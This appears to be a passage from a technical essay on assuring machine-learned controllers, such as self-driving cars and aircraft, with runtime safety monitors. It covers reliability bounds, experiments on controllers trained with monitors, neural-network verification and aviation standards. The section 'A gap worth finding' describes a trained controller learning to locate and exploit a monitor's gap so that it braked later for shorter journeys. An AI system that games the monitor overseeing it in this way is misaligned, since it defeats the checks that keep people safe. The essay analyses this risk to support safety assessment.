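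P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, which is the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for common-cause faults. With 10⁻³ for A's failure rate and 10⁻² for B's probability of imperfection, the bound is

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵,

or one failure in 50,000 demands. Suppose the engineers then improve both systems until the two figures are 10⁻⁴, about the best that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. The product falls by a factor of 1,000, but the bound only falls by half, because *C* has not changed. Past a certain point, it is a waste of effort to improve the monitor without also dealing with whatever it shares with the controller.

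*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a rule that doesn't assume the assessors' doubts are unconnected. The rule is to multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that A's failure rate is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 percent sure that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85 percent sure that the pair's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸.

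The weak point is the probability of imperfection, which Littlewood and Rushby admitted nobody had experience of assessing. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems as evidence for it. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose faults, if it has any, almost never cause a failure. *Reasoning About the Reliability of Multi-version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood (2010), extends it to real-time systems, where a correct answer that arrives too late is a failure.

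### Wrongful interventions

Sizewell's two systems wait for an emergency, but a car's controller acts all the time. For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby give one bound for dangers that the monitor misses and another for occasions when it intervenes without cause:

missed dangers per hour ≤ *M*₁ + *F*_A × *P*₁

wrongful interventions per hour ≤ *M*₂ + *F*_B × *P*₂

*F*_A is the rate at which the controller causes danger. *P*₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that lets danger through, and *P*₂ is the probability that it has a fault that makes it intervene wrongly. *F*_B is how often a monitor with the second kind of fault would intervene wrongly. *M*₁ and *M*₂ cover shared parts such as sensors.

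Suppose a learned driver would crash once in 10,000 hours, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its monitor has a fault that lets danger through, and shared parts cause a missed danger once in 100 million hours. The bound on missed dangers is

10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or one in about nine million hours. That is roughly 900 times better than the driver alone, though still 110 times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

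Suppose there is also a one-in-100 chance that the monitor has a fault that makes it brake for no reason once in 1,000 hours. Leaving shared parts aside, that gives 10⁻⁵ needless stops per hour. If one in 50 of them ends with a lorry hitting the back of the car, the monitor causes up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, nearly twice as many as it fails to prevent. The monitor is still well worth having, but the next step should be to reduce its false alarms, which Rushby calls a "danger as well as nuisance".

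American Airlines Flight 903 shows how serious a wrongful intervention can be. On 12 May 1997 the aircraft, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. Its software assumed that any roll rate reading above 40 degrees per second meant a data bus had failed. When the aircraft actually rolled that fast, the software reset the bus, and the pilots' instrument displays temporarily went blank while they were trying to recover.

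The monitor had done what its designers specified, so a lower probability of imperfection would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for that data bus. For the A340, they recommend monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, because this would have raised the alarm much earlier, probably with few false alarms.

### Better drivers with worse crashes

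Many engineers estimate the accident rate by measuring the monitor's *coverage*, the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents an accident, and multiplying the controller's rate of dangerous situations by (1 − coverage). If the monitor doesn't change, it seems reasonable to measure its coverage once and reuse the figure for every later version of the controller.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested a safety monitor with a neural network driver in a driving simulator. They saved the network at five stages of its training and had each version drive the same 2,400 test scenarios. The monitor, which contained no machine learning, tracked obstacles with laser scans and braked when the car came too close to one. For each crash, they replayed the run with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds, and recorded whether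 it prevented the crash.

| Controller and traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second version, normal traffic | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Fifth version, normal traffic | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Second version, twice as many vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Fifth version, twice as many vehicles | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

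The fifth version drove better than the second on its own, but the monitored car was slightly less safe with it in normal traffic and 18 percent less safe in heavier traffic. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. An engineer who applied the second version's coverage to the fifth would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39 percent.

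The simulated car was extremely unsafe, and the study followed only one course of training, so these figures don't apply to real cars. The study also understates one risk, because its monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have shown that the effect exists and that a safety case must address it.

Retraining the controller doesn't affect the guarantee if all the guarantee's premises hold, but it can make measurements of the monitor's coverage out of date. Developers who rely on those measurements would have to test the whole vehicle again after every retraining. Littlewood and Rushby's bound is safer here because it already assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor misses every danger. But calculating the bound still requires an up-to-date failure rate for the controller.

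### A gap worth finding

The network in the driving simulator trained without the monitor, so its training did not reward finding the monitor's weaknesses. A controller that trains with its monitor might learn to find them.

If all five premises hold exactly, even an optimiser that searches every possible sequence of requests can get no further than the hostile controller that stopped just short of the wall.

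Suppose the monitor has one small gap and wrongly approves one in a million of a random controller's requests. At ten requests a second, a random controller finds the gap about once every 28 hours, but a controller that has learned where the gap is can use it at every opportunity. The failure rate that testers measure with random requests is therefore a poor predictor of the rate with a trained controller.

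Whether a controller learns to exploit the gap depends on what its training rewards. The monitor that drops the fraction from the speed reserves 27.6 metres for stopping from 21 m/s but only 25 metres from 20.9 m/s, so a controller rewarded for short journeys can gain time by approaching slightly more slowly and braking later. A heavy penalty for hitting the wall would discourage this, but developers who believe the monitor makes crashes impossible may leave the penalty out.

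Training with the monitor can also undermine Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication, which relies on B's imperfection saying nothing about whether A will fail. Suppose a controller that trained with a sound monitor causes danger once in 10,000 hours, while one that trained with a faulty monitor has learned to exploit the fault and causes danger once in ten hours. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor is faulty, the average rate of missed dangers could be as high as

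10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴ per hour.

An assessor who multiplied the usual 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻³ would get 10⁻⁷, which is 1,000 times too low. To avoid this mistake, testers have to measure the danger rate of the controller they intend to use, with the monitor switched off.

### Do controllers come to depend on the monitor?

In the largest experiment on this question, monitored controllers sometimes still failed. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used reinforcement learning to train 880 controllers to balance a simulated pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Some trained without a monitor, and the rest trained with one of four monitor designs. The team then tested every controller 100 times with the monitor on and off.

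The table gives average success rates in the docking tasks for one learning algorithm and a Simplex monitor that simulates its fallback. A penalty means the controller lost some reward whenever the monitor intervened during training.

| Task and training | Success with the monitor on | Success with the monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, penalty | 73% | 46% |
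| Three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, penalty | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, the controllers trained without a penalty came to depend heavily on the monitor. The monitor limited the spacecraft's speed during the approach, and many of these controllers could not dock without it. A penalty reduced the dependence in two dimensions, and in three dimensions the controllers trained with a penalty did as well without the monitor as with it. The pendulum controllers succeeded every time, with the monitor on or off. Controllers trained in the same way could also differ, because the random numbers used to start training partly determined whether a controller became dependent.

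The most reliable method overall was to train without a monitor and penalise violations of the safety limits. This is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. For training on a real machine, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a monitor and penalising the controller when the monitor intervenes. The best monitors for learning were Simplex designs with a stored safe set, which intervene only at the last moment and so let the controller try more actions.

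These results also show why testers should switch the monitor off when they measure a controller's failure rate. In two dimensions, the controllers trained without a penalty failed 8 percent of their tasks with the monitor on and 66 percent with it off. Not every failed docking is dangerous, but the failure rate with the monitor on is a poor measure of the controller itself.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a benefit from training with a monitor. Its controllers learned to control a machine while updating their commands as seldom as possible. Without the monitor and its penalty, the average time between updates fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, and the controllers for a cart-pole and a quadrotor also did worse. Since both were removed together, the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Hamilton and colleagues warn about comparisons in this field, because almost all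 the claimed advantages of safe-learning methods disappeared when they repeated earlier studies under equal conditions.

### Learning from refused requests

What the controller learns from a refusal depends on what goes into its training data. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of training a network to balance a pendulum. In both, the monitor refused unrecoverable actions, those after which the fallback could no longer guarantee safety. In one, the network learned from the fallback's replacement action as if it had chosen that action itself. In the other, the network learned from its own refused action, with a large penalty attached, and the run then ended safely.

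The team then tested each network from 1,000 random starting states, stopping a run when the network requested an unrecoverable action. The networks that had learned from replacements made such a request in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The networks that had learned from penalties never did in 500 steps. The result was the same with two learning algorithms, and also when the replacements were random safe actions. The networks trained with replacements had seen only safe actions, so they could not learn which ones were unsafe.

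This seems to conflict with Hamilton and colleagues' study, in which pendulum controllers balanced perfectly without a monitor even when trained without penalties. A likely reason is that the controllers' training data recorded the action they requested, not the one the monitor substituted.

Neural Simplex also continues training after installation. When the monitor hands control to the fallback, the network keeps proposing actions, and software simulates what each one would have done. The network learns from these results, and the monitor returns control to it once the danger has passed.

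Phan and colleagues tried this with a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates of the network. They then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting states:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable request | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |

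Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover actually met. The improvement wasn't steady, and after 20,000 updates the network's average reward was lower than before retraining.

The second test used an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback can only switch off the pump, because insulin can't be removed once it is in the body. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test, the original network made an unrecoverable request in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained network made none.

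Retraining greatly reduced the controllers' dependence on the monitor, but they still needed it. The rover's network still made an unrecoverable request in 0.8 percent of runs. The pancreas network made none, but by the 3/*n* rule that result rules out only failure rates above about 0.3 percent of runs.

These simulations also used a monitor whose model matched the simulated world. On a real machine the model may not match, and a controller that learns from refusals gets no penalty for a dangerous request that the monitor passes. It learns to avoid what the monitor refuses, so it learns to be safe only if the monitor is right. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a monitor's alerts would further reduce the monitor's coverage, but leave the question to future work.

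### The X-62A

Learned controllers have also flown a real fighter, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental control software. They first flew it in December 2022, under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

The aircraft has automatic "safety trips" that disconnect experimental software when the flight passes preset limits. Safety pilots on board could also switch the software off. DARPA said in 2024 that the pilots had not needed to during the dogfights.

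That is an impressive result for the controllers, but weak evidence about how often they would fail. The programme had made only 21 test flights by then. Even if none of them had included a dangerous failure, the 3/*n* rule would exclude only rates above about one in seven flights. The pilots may also have left their switch unused because the software flew well, or because the safety trips acted in time. To tell which, one would need to know how often the trips disconnected the software and what it was about to do each time.

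## Guarding the learned part or assuring it directly

The X-62A flew with both a well-trained controller and a set of safety trips, and engineers disagree about which deserves more effort. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two positions. On the *dependability* view, nobody can know enough about a learned component to rely on it, so other parts of the system have to guard it. On the *trustworthiness* view, engineers can find out enough about the component to rely on it if they control how they build it and then analyse the result. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for the dependability view, though they describe a spectrum between the two and see merit in both.

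### The case for a guard

The dependability view comes from methods that have worked for conventional critical systems. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that these methods require developers to understand almost completely how the system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and how anyone can be sure that the implementation is correct. Developers of a neural network can't meet the first requirement, because they can't determine the reasons for its behaviour from its weights, and testing can't make up for that lack of understanding.

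The remedy is to treat the network as an untrusted black box and check its outputs. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and want engineers to pursue the second. They argue that further training is bound to leave some defects in a language model, because there are huge numbers of them and each is rare. The argument applies to any network improved this way, and Butler and Finelli met the same difficulty in ordinary software. Because a guard checks only the network's outputs, it can work without anyone knowing which defects remain.

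Automatic emergency braking is a simple guard of this kind. As of 2024, US rules were due to require it on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. A simple sensor such as a radar detects what is ahead, and conventional software based on the car's dynamics decides when to brake. Engineers can assure it strongly for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it may brake for no reason, brake hard when slowing a little earlier would have been enough, or cause a rear-end collision, and that it does nothing about other dangers.

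One proposal is to add a middle layer between the main software and the emergency system. Suppose a car's main software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system can't tell what the object is, so it will brake hard when the car gets close. A second learned system with a simpler model of the road could have treated the object as a possible danger and changed lanes much earlier. Nobody can assure this second system to the dependability standard, but the safety argument doesn't depend on it. The second system only has to reduce how often the emergency system acts.

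Most driving decisions need a more capable guard than a radar. To check that a lane change is safe, for example, the guard must simulate it in a model of the surroundings, which learned perception software normally builds. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore concede that the guard may itself need AI, preferably of a different kind from the main software. For the longer term they propose *predictive processing*, in which perception software predicts what the sensors will report next and corrects its model of the world when the readings differ. A large error would trigger slower, more careful reasoning or a switch to another model. They call assured perception the important long-term challenge.

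The same concession applies to systems built around a general-purpose language model, where the checker will probably involve more AI. In some cases, though, conventional software can prove that a generated program is correct.

### How a verifier bounds a network

Supporters of the trustworthiness view can cite mathematical proofs about the weights. A *neural-network verifier* takes a network, a region of inputs and a requirement on the outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the region produces an output that meets the requirement. It can't run the network on every input, so it calculates with ranges instead of single numbers.

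Suppose a tiny network decides how hard the car brakes near the wall. Its only input, *x*, measures how far the light is from normal, from −1 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). It has two neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2 + *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, 2*x*)

braking *y* = 4 + *h*₁ − *h*₂

The requirement is that the car brakes at 4 m/s² or more in any light within the range.

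The crudest method calculates the range of each value in the network one step at a time. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *h*₁ lies between 1 and 3, and *h*₂ between 0 and 2. The lowest possible braking then seems to be 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 m/s², which is too weak. But this figure combines the value of *h*₁ in the darkest light with the value of *h*₂ in the brightest, which can't occur together, so the verifier has neither found a fault nor ruled one out.

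It can try again after splitting the region, a method called *branch and bound*. For *x* from −1 to 0, *h*₁ is at least 1 and *h*₂ is 0, so *y* is at least 5. For *x* from 0 to 1, *h*₁ is at least 2 and *h*₂ is at most 2, so *y* is at least 4. Every permitted *x* falls in one of the two halves, so the car always brakes hard enough.

*Linear bound propagation* gets a better answer without splitting, by keeping track of how each neuron depends on *x*. Between −1 and 1, *h*₂ is never more than 1 + *x*, and *h*₁ is exactly 2 + *x*. Therefore

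*y* ≥ 4 + (2 + *x*) − (1 + *x*) = 5.

The *x* cancels, and the network reaches its true minimum of 5 at *x* = 1. If the requirement had been 5.5 m/s², the verifier could have returned *x* = 1 as a counterexample.

The best tools combine both methods and run them on graphics processors. Splitting takes the most computation. If each split divides every region in two, 30 rounds produce about a billion regions, and a large network may have many thousands of neurons whose behaviour is undecided. A verifier may therefore run out of time before it reaches an answer.

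### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams, 16 sets of problems in the main track and nine in a second one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report eleven teams with 13 tools, 24 sets in the main track and six in the second. Many of the networks had come from earlier years. These examples from 2026 show the range:

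| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for small control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certified set is safe and forward invariant |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten requirements on the turns it advises |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The estimate stays in range, or moves in the right direction, when sensor readings change |
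| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The label stays the same after small changes to the pixels |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The same, for one pixel up to all of them |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that formal methods could verify networks with few inputs, but not networks as large as perception needs, which also lack formal specifications. Their claim about size now looks too pessimistic. Two sets in the 2026 competition contained 400 problems about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN left only 209 problems unsettled in the whole track, so it must have settled at least 191 of those 400. The 138-million-parameter network is a weaker example, because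 only 18 problems involved it and the number the tool settled can't be worked out from the overall total.

The second part of the objection, about specifications, is much harder to answer. The usual requirement for an image network is *local robustness*, which means that the label of a particular test image stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. In one set that amount is a single step on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. Another set covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 20 m/s travels in half a millionth of a second.

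Even these modest guarantees come with lower accuracy. Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, which researchers call *certified training*. One such network, trained on small colour photographs to withstand changes of 2/255, classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0 percent. When the same design was trained for 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

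None of these proofs establishes that a network will notice a child, because they cover only images almost identical to ones somebody has already chosen, and nobody can write a formula that picks out every image with a child in it. Some researchers work around this by attaching a *generator*, a second network that draws an image from a few numbers. In one set of problems, the generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, with four more numbers to vary the surroundings, and the verifier has to prove that a network's distance estimate matches the intended distance. In another, the generator supplies images to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, so the requirement can refer to the aircraft's position and heading. Stating requirements in physical quantities rather than pixels is a real advance, but the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, and a camera may take others.

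Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems settled, was not among the eight, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. The organisers want each tool to eventually supply a proof that another program can check. Certified control divides the work similarly for driving decisions.

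Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds them, so an output very close to the limit can pass on one machine and fail on another. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software that rechecks counterexamples and created a separate category for those that miss the output requirement by up to 0.0001. A developer can avoid most of these problems by proving a slightly stricter requirement than the car needs.

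### Statistics, data and training

When engineers can't prove a bound on a network's output, they can use a probabilistic one. Two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, offer this through conformal prediction, which some monitors also use to recognise unfamiliar images. It handles large networks and inputs better than a proof does because it uses samples of the network's behaviour instead of tracking a range of values through every layer. As in those monitors, the bound's reliability depends on how closely the samples match the inputs the network receives in use.

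Developers can also gather evidence by controlling the training data, listing the conditions in which the car will drive, such as dusk, rain and glare, and checking that the data contain enough examples of each. A tester can then trace a test back to an item on the list, which restores some of what Koopman and Wagner found missing from machine learning. Checking the data doesn't establish that the network learned the right thing from those examples.

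Supporters of the trustworthiness view can admit that each of these kinds of evidence has an obvious gap. Their better argument is that most cars and robots already depend on learned perception. If the monitor uses it too, engineers who decline to study the network leave a large part of the risk unexamined.

### Deriving the network's requirement from the system's

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose using both approaches, linked by *contracts*. A contract states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what its output should then satisfy. For the car approaching the wall, engineers could derive one by working backwards:

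1. The car must not touch the wall.
2. The monitor can ensure this if the distance it receives is never more than 3 metres too long.
3. The perception network's contract is therefore that, in daylight and with at least ten images a second, the reported distance exceeds the true one by at most 3 metres.
4. Before the car goes into service, engineers use verification and tests to look for violations of that limit.
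5. On the road, the monitor subtracts 3 metres from each reading and checks that the light and the image rate are as assumed.

If an assumption fails, the network's software should report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of passing on an unreliable distance estimate. A Simplex design then switches control to a verified fallback. Zheng and colleagues expect formal verification to scale badly to *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models now used in some robots and vehicles, so they focus the proofs on interfaces and smaller components.

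Engineers no longer have to guess which property of the network is worth proving, because they can derive it from the stopping distance. The contract also specifies what the monitor has to check. The monitor can check only the assumptions, not the 3-metre limit itself, because it never has the true distance. Ruchkin's earlier work on underwater vehicles had the same problem.

The contract would also need maintenance. Zheng and colleagues want it to change along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions, so a developer who retrains every week would have to renew some of the evidence every week. Avoiding that work was one of the main reasons for having a monitor. Zheng and colleagues don't measure how much work this would take, because their paper is a research agenda.

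Verification can also help build the monitor. Engineers often struggle to find a function that marks out the safe set, but a small network can learn one. A verifier then tries to prove that every state the network marks as safe is inside the envelope, and that the set is forward invariant. This is a good use of machine learning because a training mistake leads to a failed proof rather than a crash. The first row of the table of competition problems covers this task. The largest of these problems have six state variables, which is also about the limit for calculating the safe set on a grid.

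### Where the views part

Much of the dispute is about whether a machine can sense its surroundings without learning. Conventional software can find the painted line on a runway, and a radar can detect a lorry stopped ahead, but neither can determine whether a person at the kerb is about to cross.

A guard that has to recognise such things will probably be learned, in which case engineers still need evidence about a learned component. This weakens the dependability view more than its supporters usually admit. Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel bound needs a monitor with a good chance of being perfect, which is hard to claim for a neural network that interprets camera images. Making the guard different from the main software, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, would help, but how much is uncertain.

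Recognising that something is in the way is easier than driving through a city, so the guard's network can be smaller and its requirement easier to state. The effort may still be better spent on a guard, even if the guard uses machine learning.

The other disagreement is about whether engineers need to understand how a network works. A verifier can prove that a network's output stays within limits without explaining why. That may be enough for a network with five inputs, such as ACAS Xu. If no aircraft state in the region can produce a forbidden turn, an engineer doesn't need to know what each neuron does. For a camera network, the proofs cover only tiny neighbourhoods around chosen images. To be confident about the images in between, engineers would have to understand the network's weights as they understand conventional code, and nobody does. On present evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby are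 right to require this understanding for camera networks, but too strict in requiring it for small networks.

### What the rules accept

The standards and regulators differ on whether a monitor reduces the evidence that a developer has to produce about the learned part.

ASTM's F3269 comes closest to the dependability view. The first edition, from 2017, describes how to bound the flight of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite it as an endorsement of runtime guards. The 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. The purpose of the standard is to let a monitor reduce the evidence a developer needs. The developer may include a function that nobody can assure to the usual level, provided that the monitor and the fallback are good enough to contain it. But F3269 is voluntary, so the developer still has to persuade the aviation authority to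 accept this approach for a particular aircraft.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, covers AI and functional safety across industries. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that controls equipment protected by a conventional safety function. In the second case, most of the evidence concerns the conventional part, so a monitor again reduces what developers must show about the learned part. As a technical report, the document sets no binding requirements. A more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation in 2025.

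The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence about the learned part first. Its concept paper on machine learning, which reached a second issue in March 2024, sets objectives for the training data, the training process and the explanations the system gives its users. If an applicant can't fully meet them, an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup, can deal with the remaining risk, but the applicant still has to collect the rest of the evidence. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The rules do not appear to be final yet.

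The FAA's 2024 roadmap offers no reduction. It lists runtime assurance only as a research topic, and it sets different demands for frozen systems and those still learning, although the monitor's guarantee covers both. The FAA still has good reason for caution, because it would have to be satisfied that all five premises hold, and because Terrosi and colleagues' driving experiment showed that an imperfect monitor can become less effective as the controller improves.

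SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviews the existing aviation standards and explains why engineers can't reliably use them for AI. The same committee then drafted SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 to fill that gap. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from August to mid-September of that year. The committee was then aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE has also listed a target of 31 December 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early October.

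The draft is a standard for developing the learned part, so adding a monitor does not replace following it. A monitor can still reduce the work indirectly, because ARP4754, the industry's guidance for whole aircraft systems, lets engineers assign a less demanding level of assurance to a part, within limits, if an independent part protects against its errors. A monitor that relies on the controller's own perception software would be hard to justify as independent.

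The existing standards for avionics software are not enough for AI because nobody can trace a model's weights to a written requirement, even when the weights are frozen. EUROCAE's page for the working group describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. That isn't the real obstacle, because the first version of the new standard is limited to frozen models, which removes the non-determinism, and the existing standards still don't suffice.
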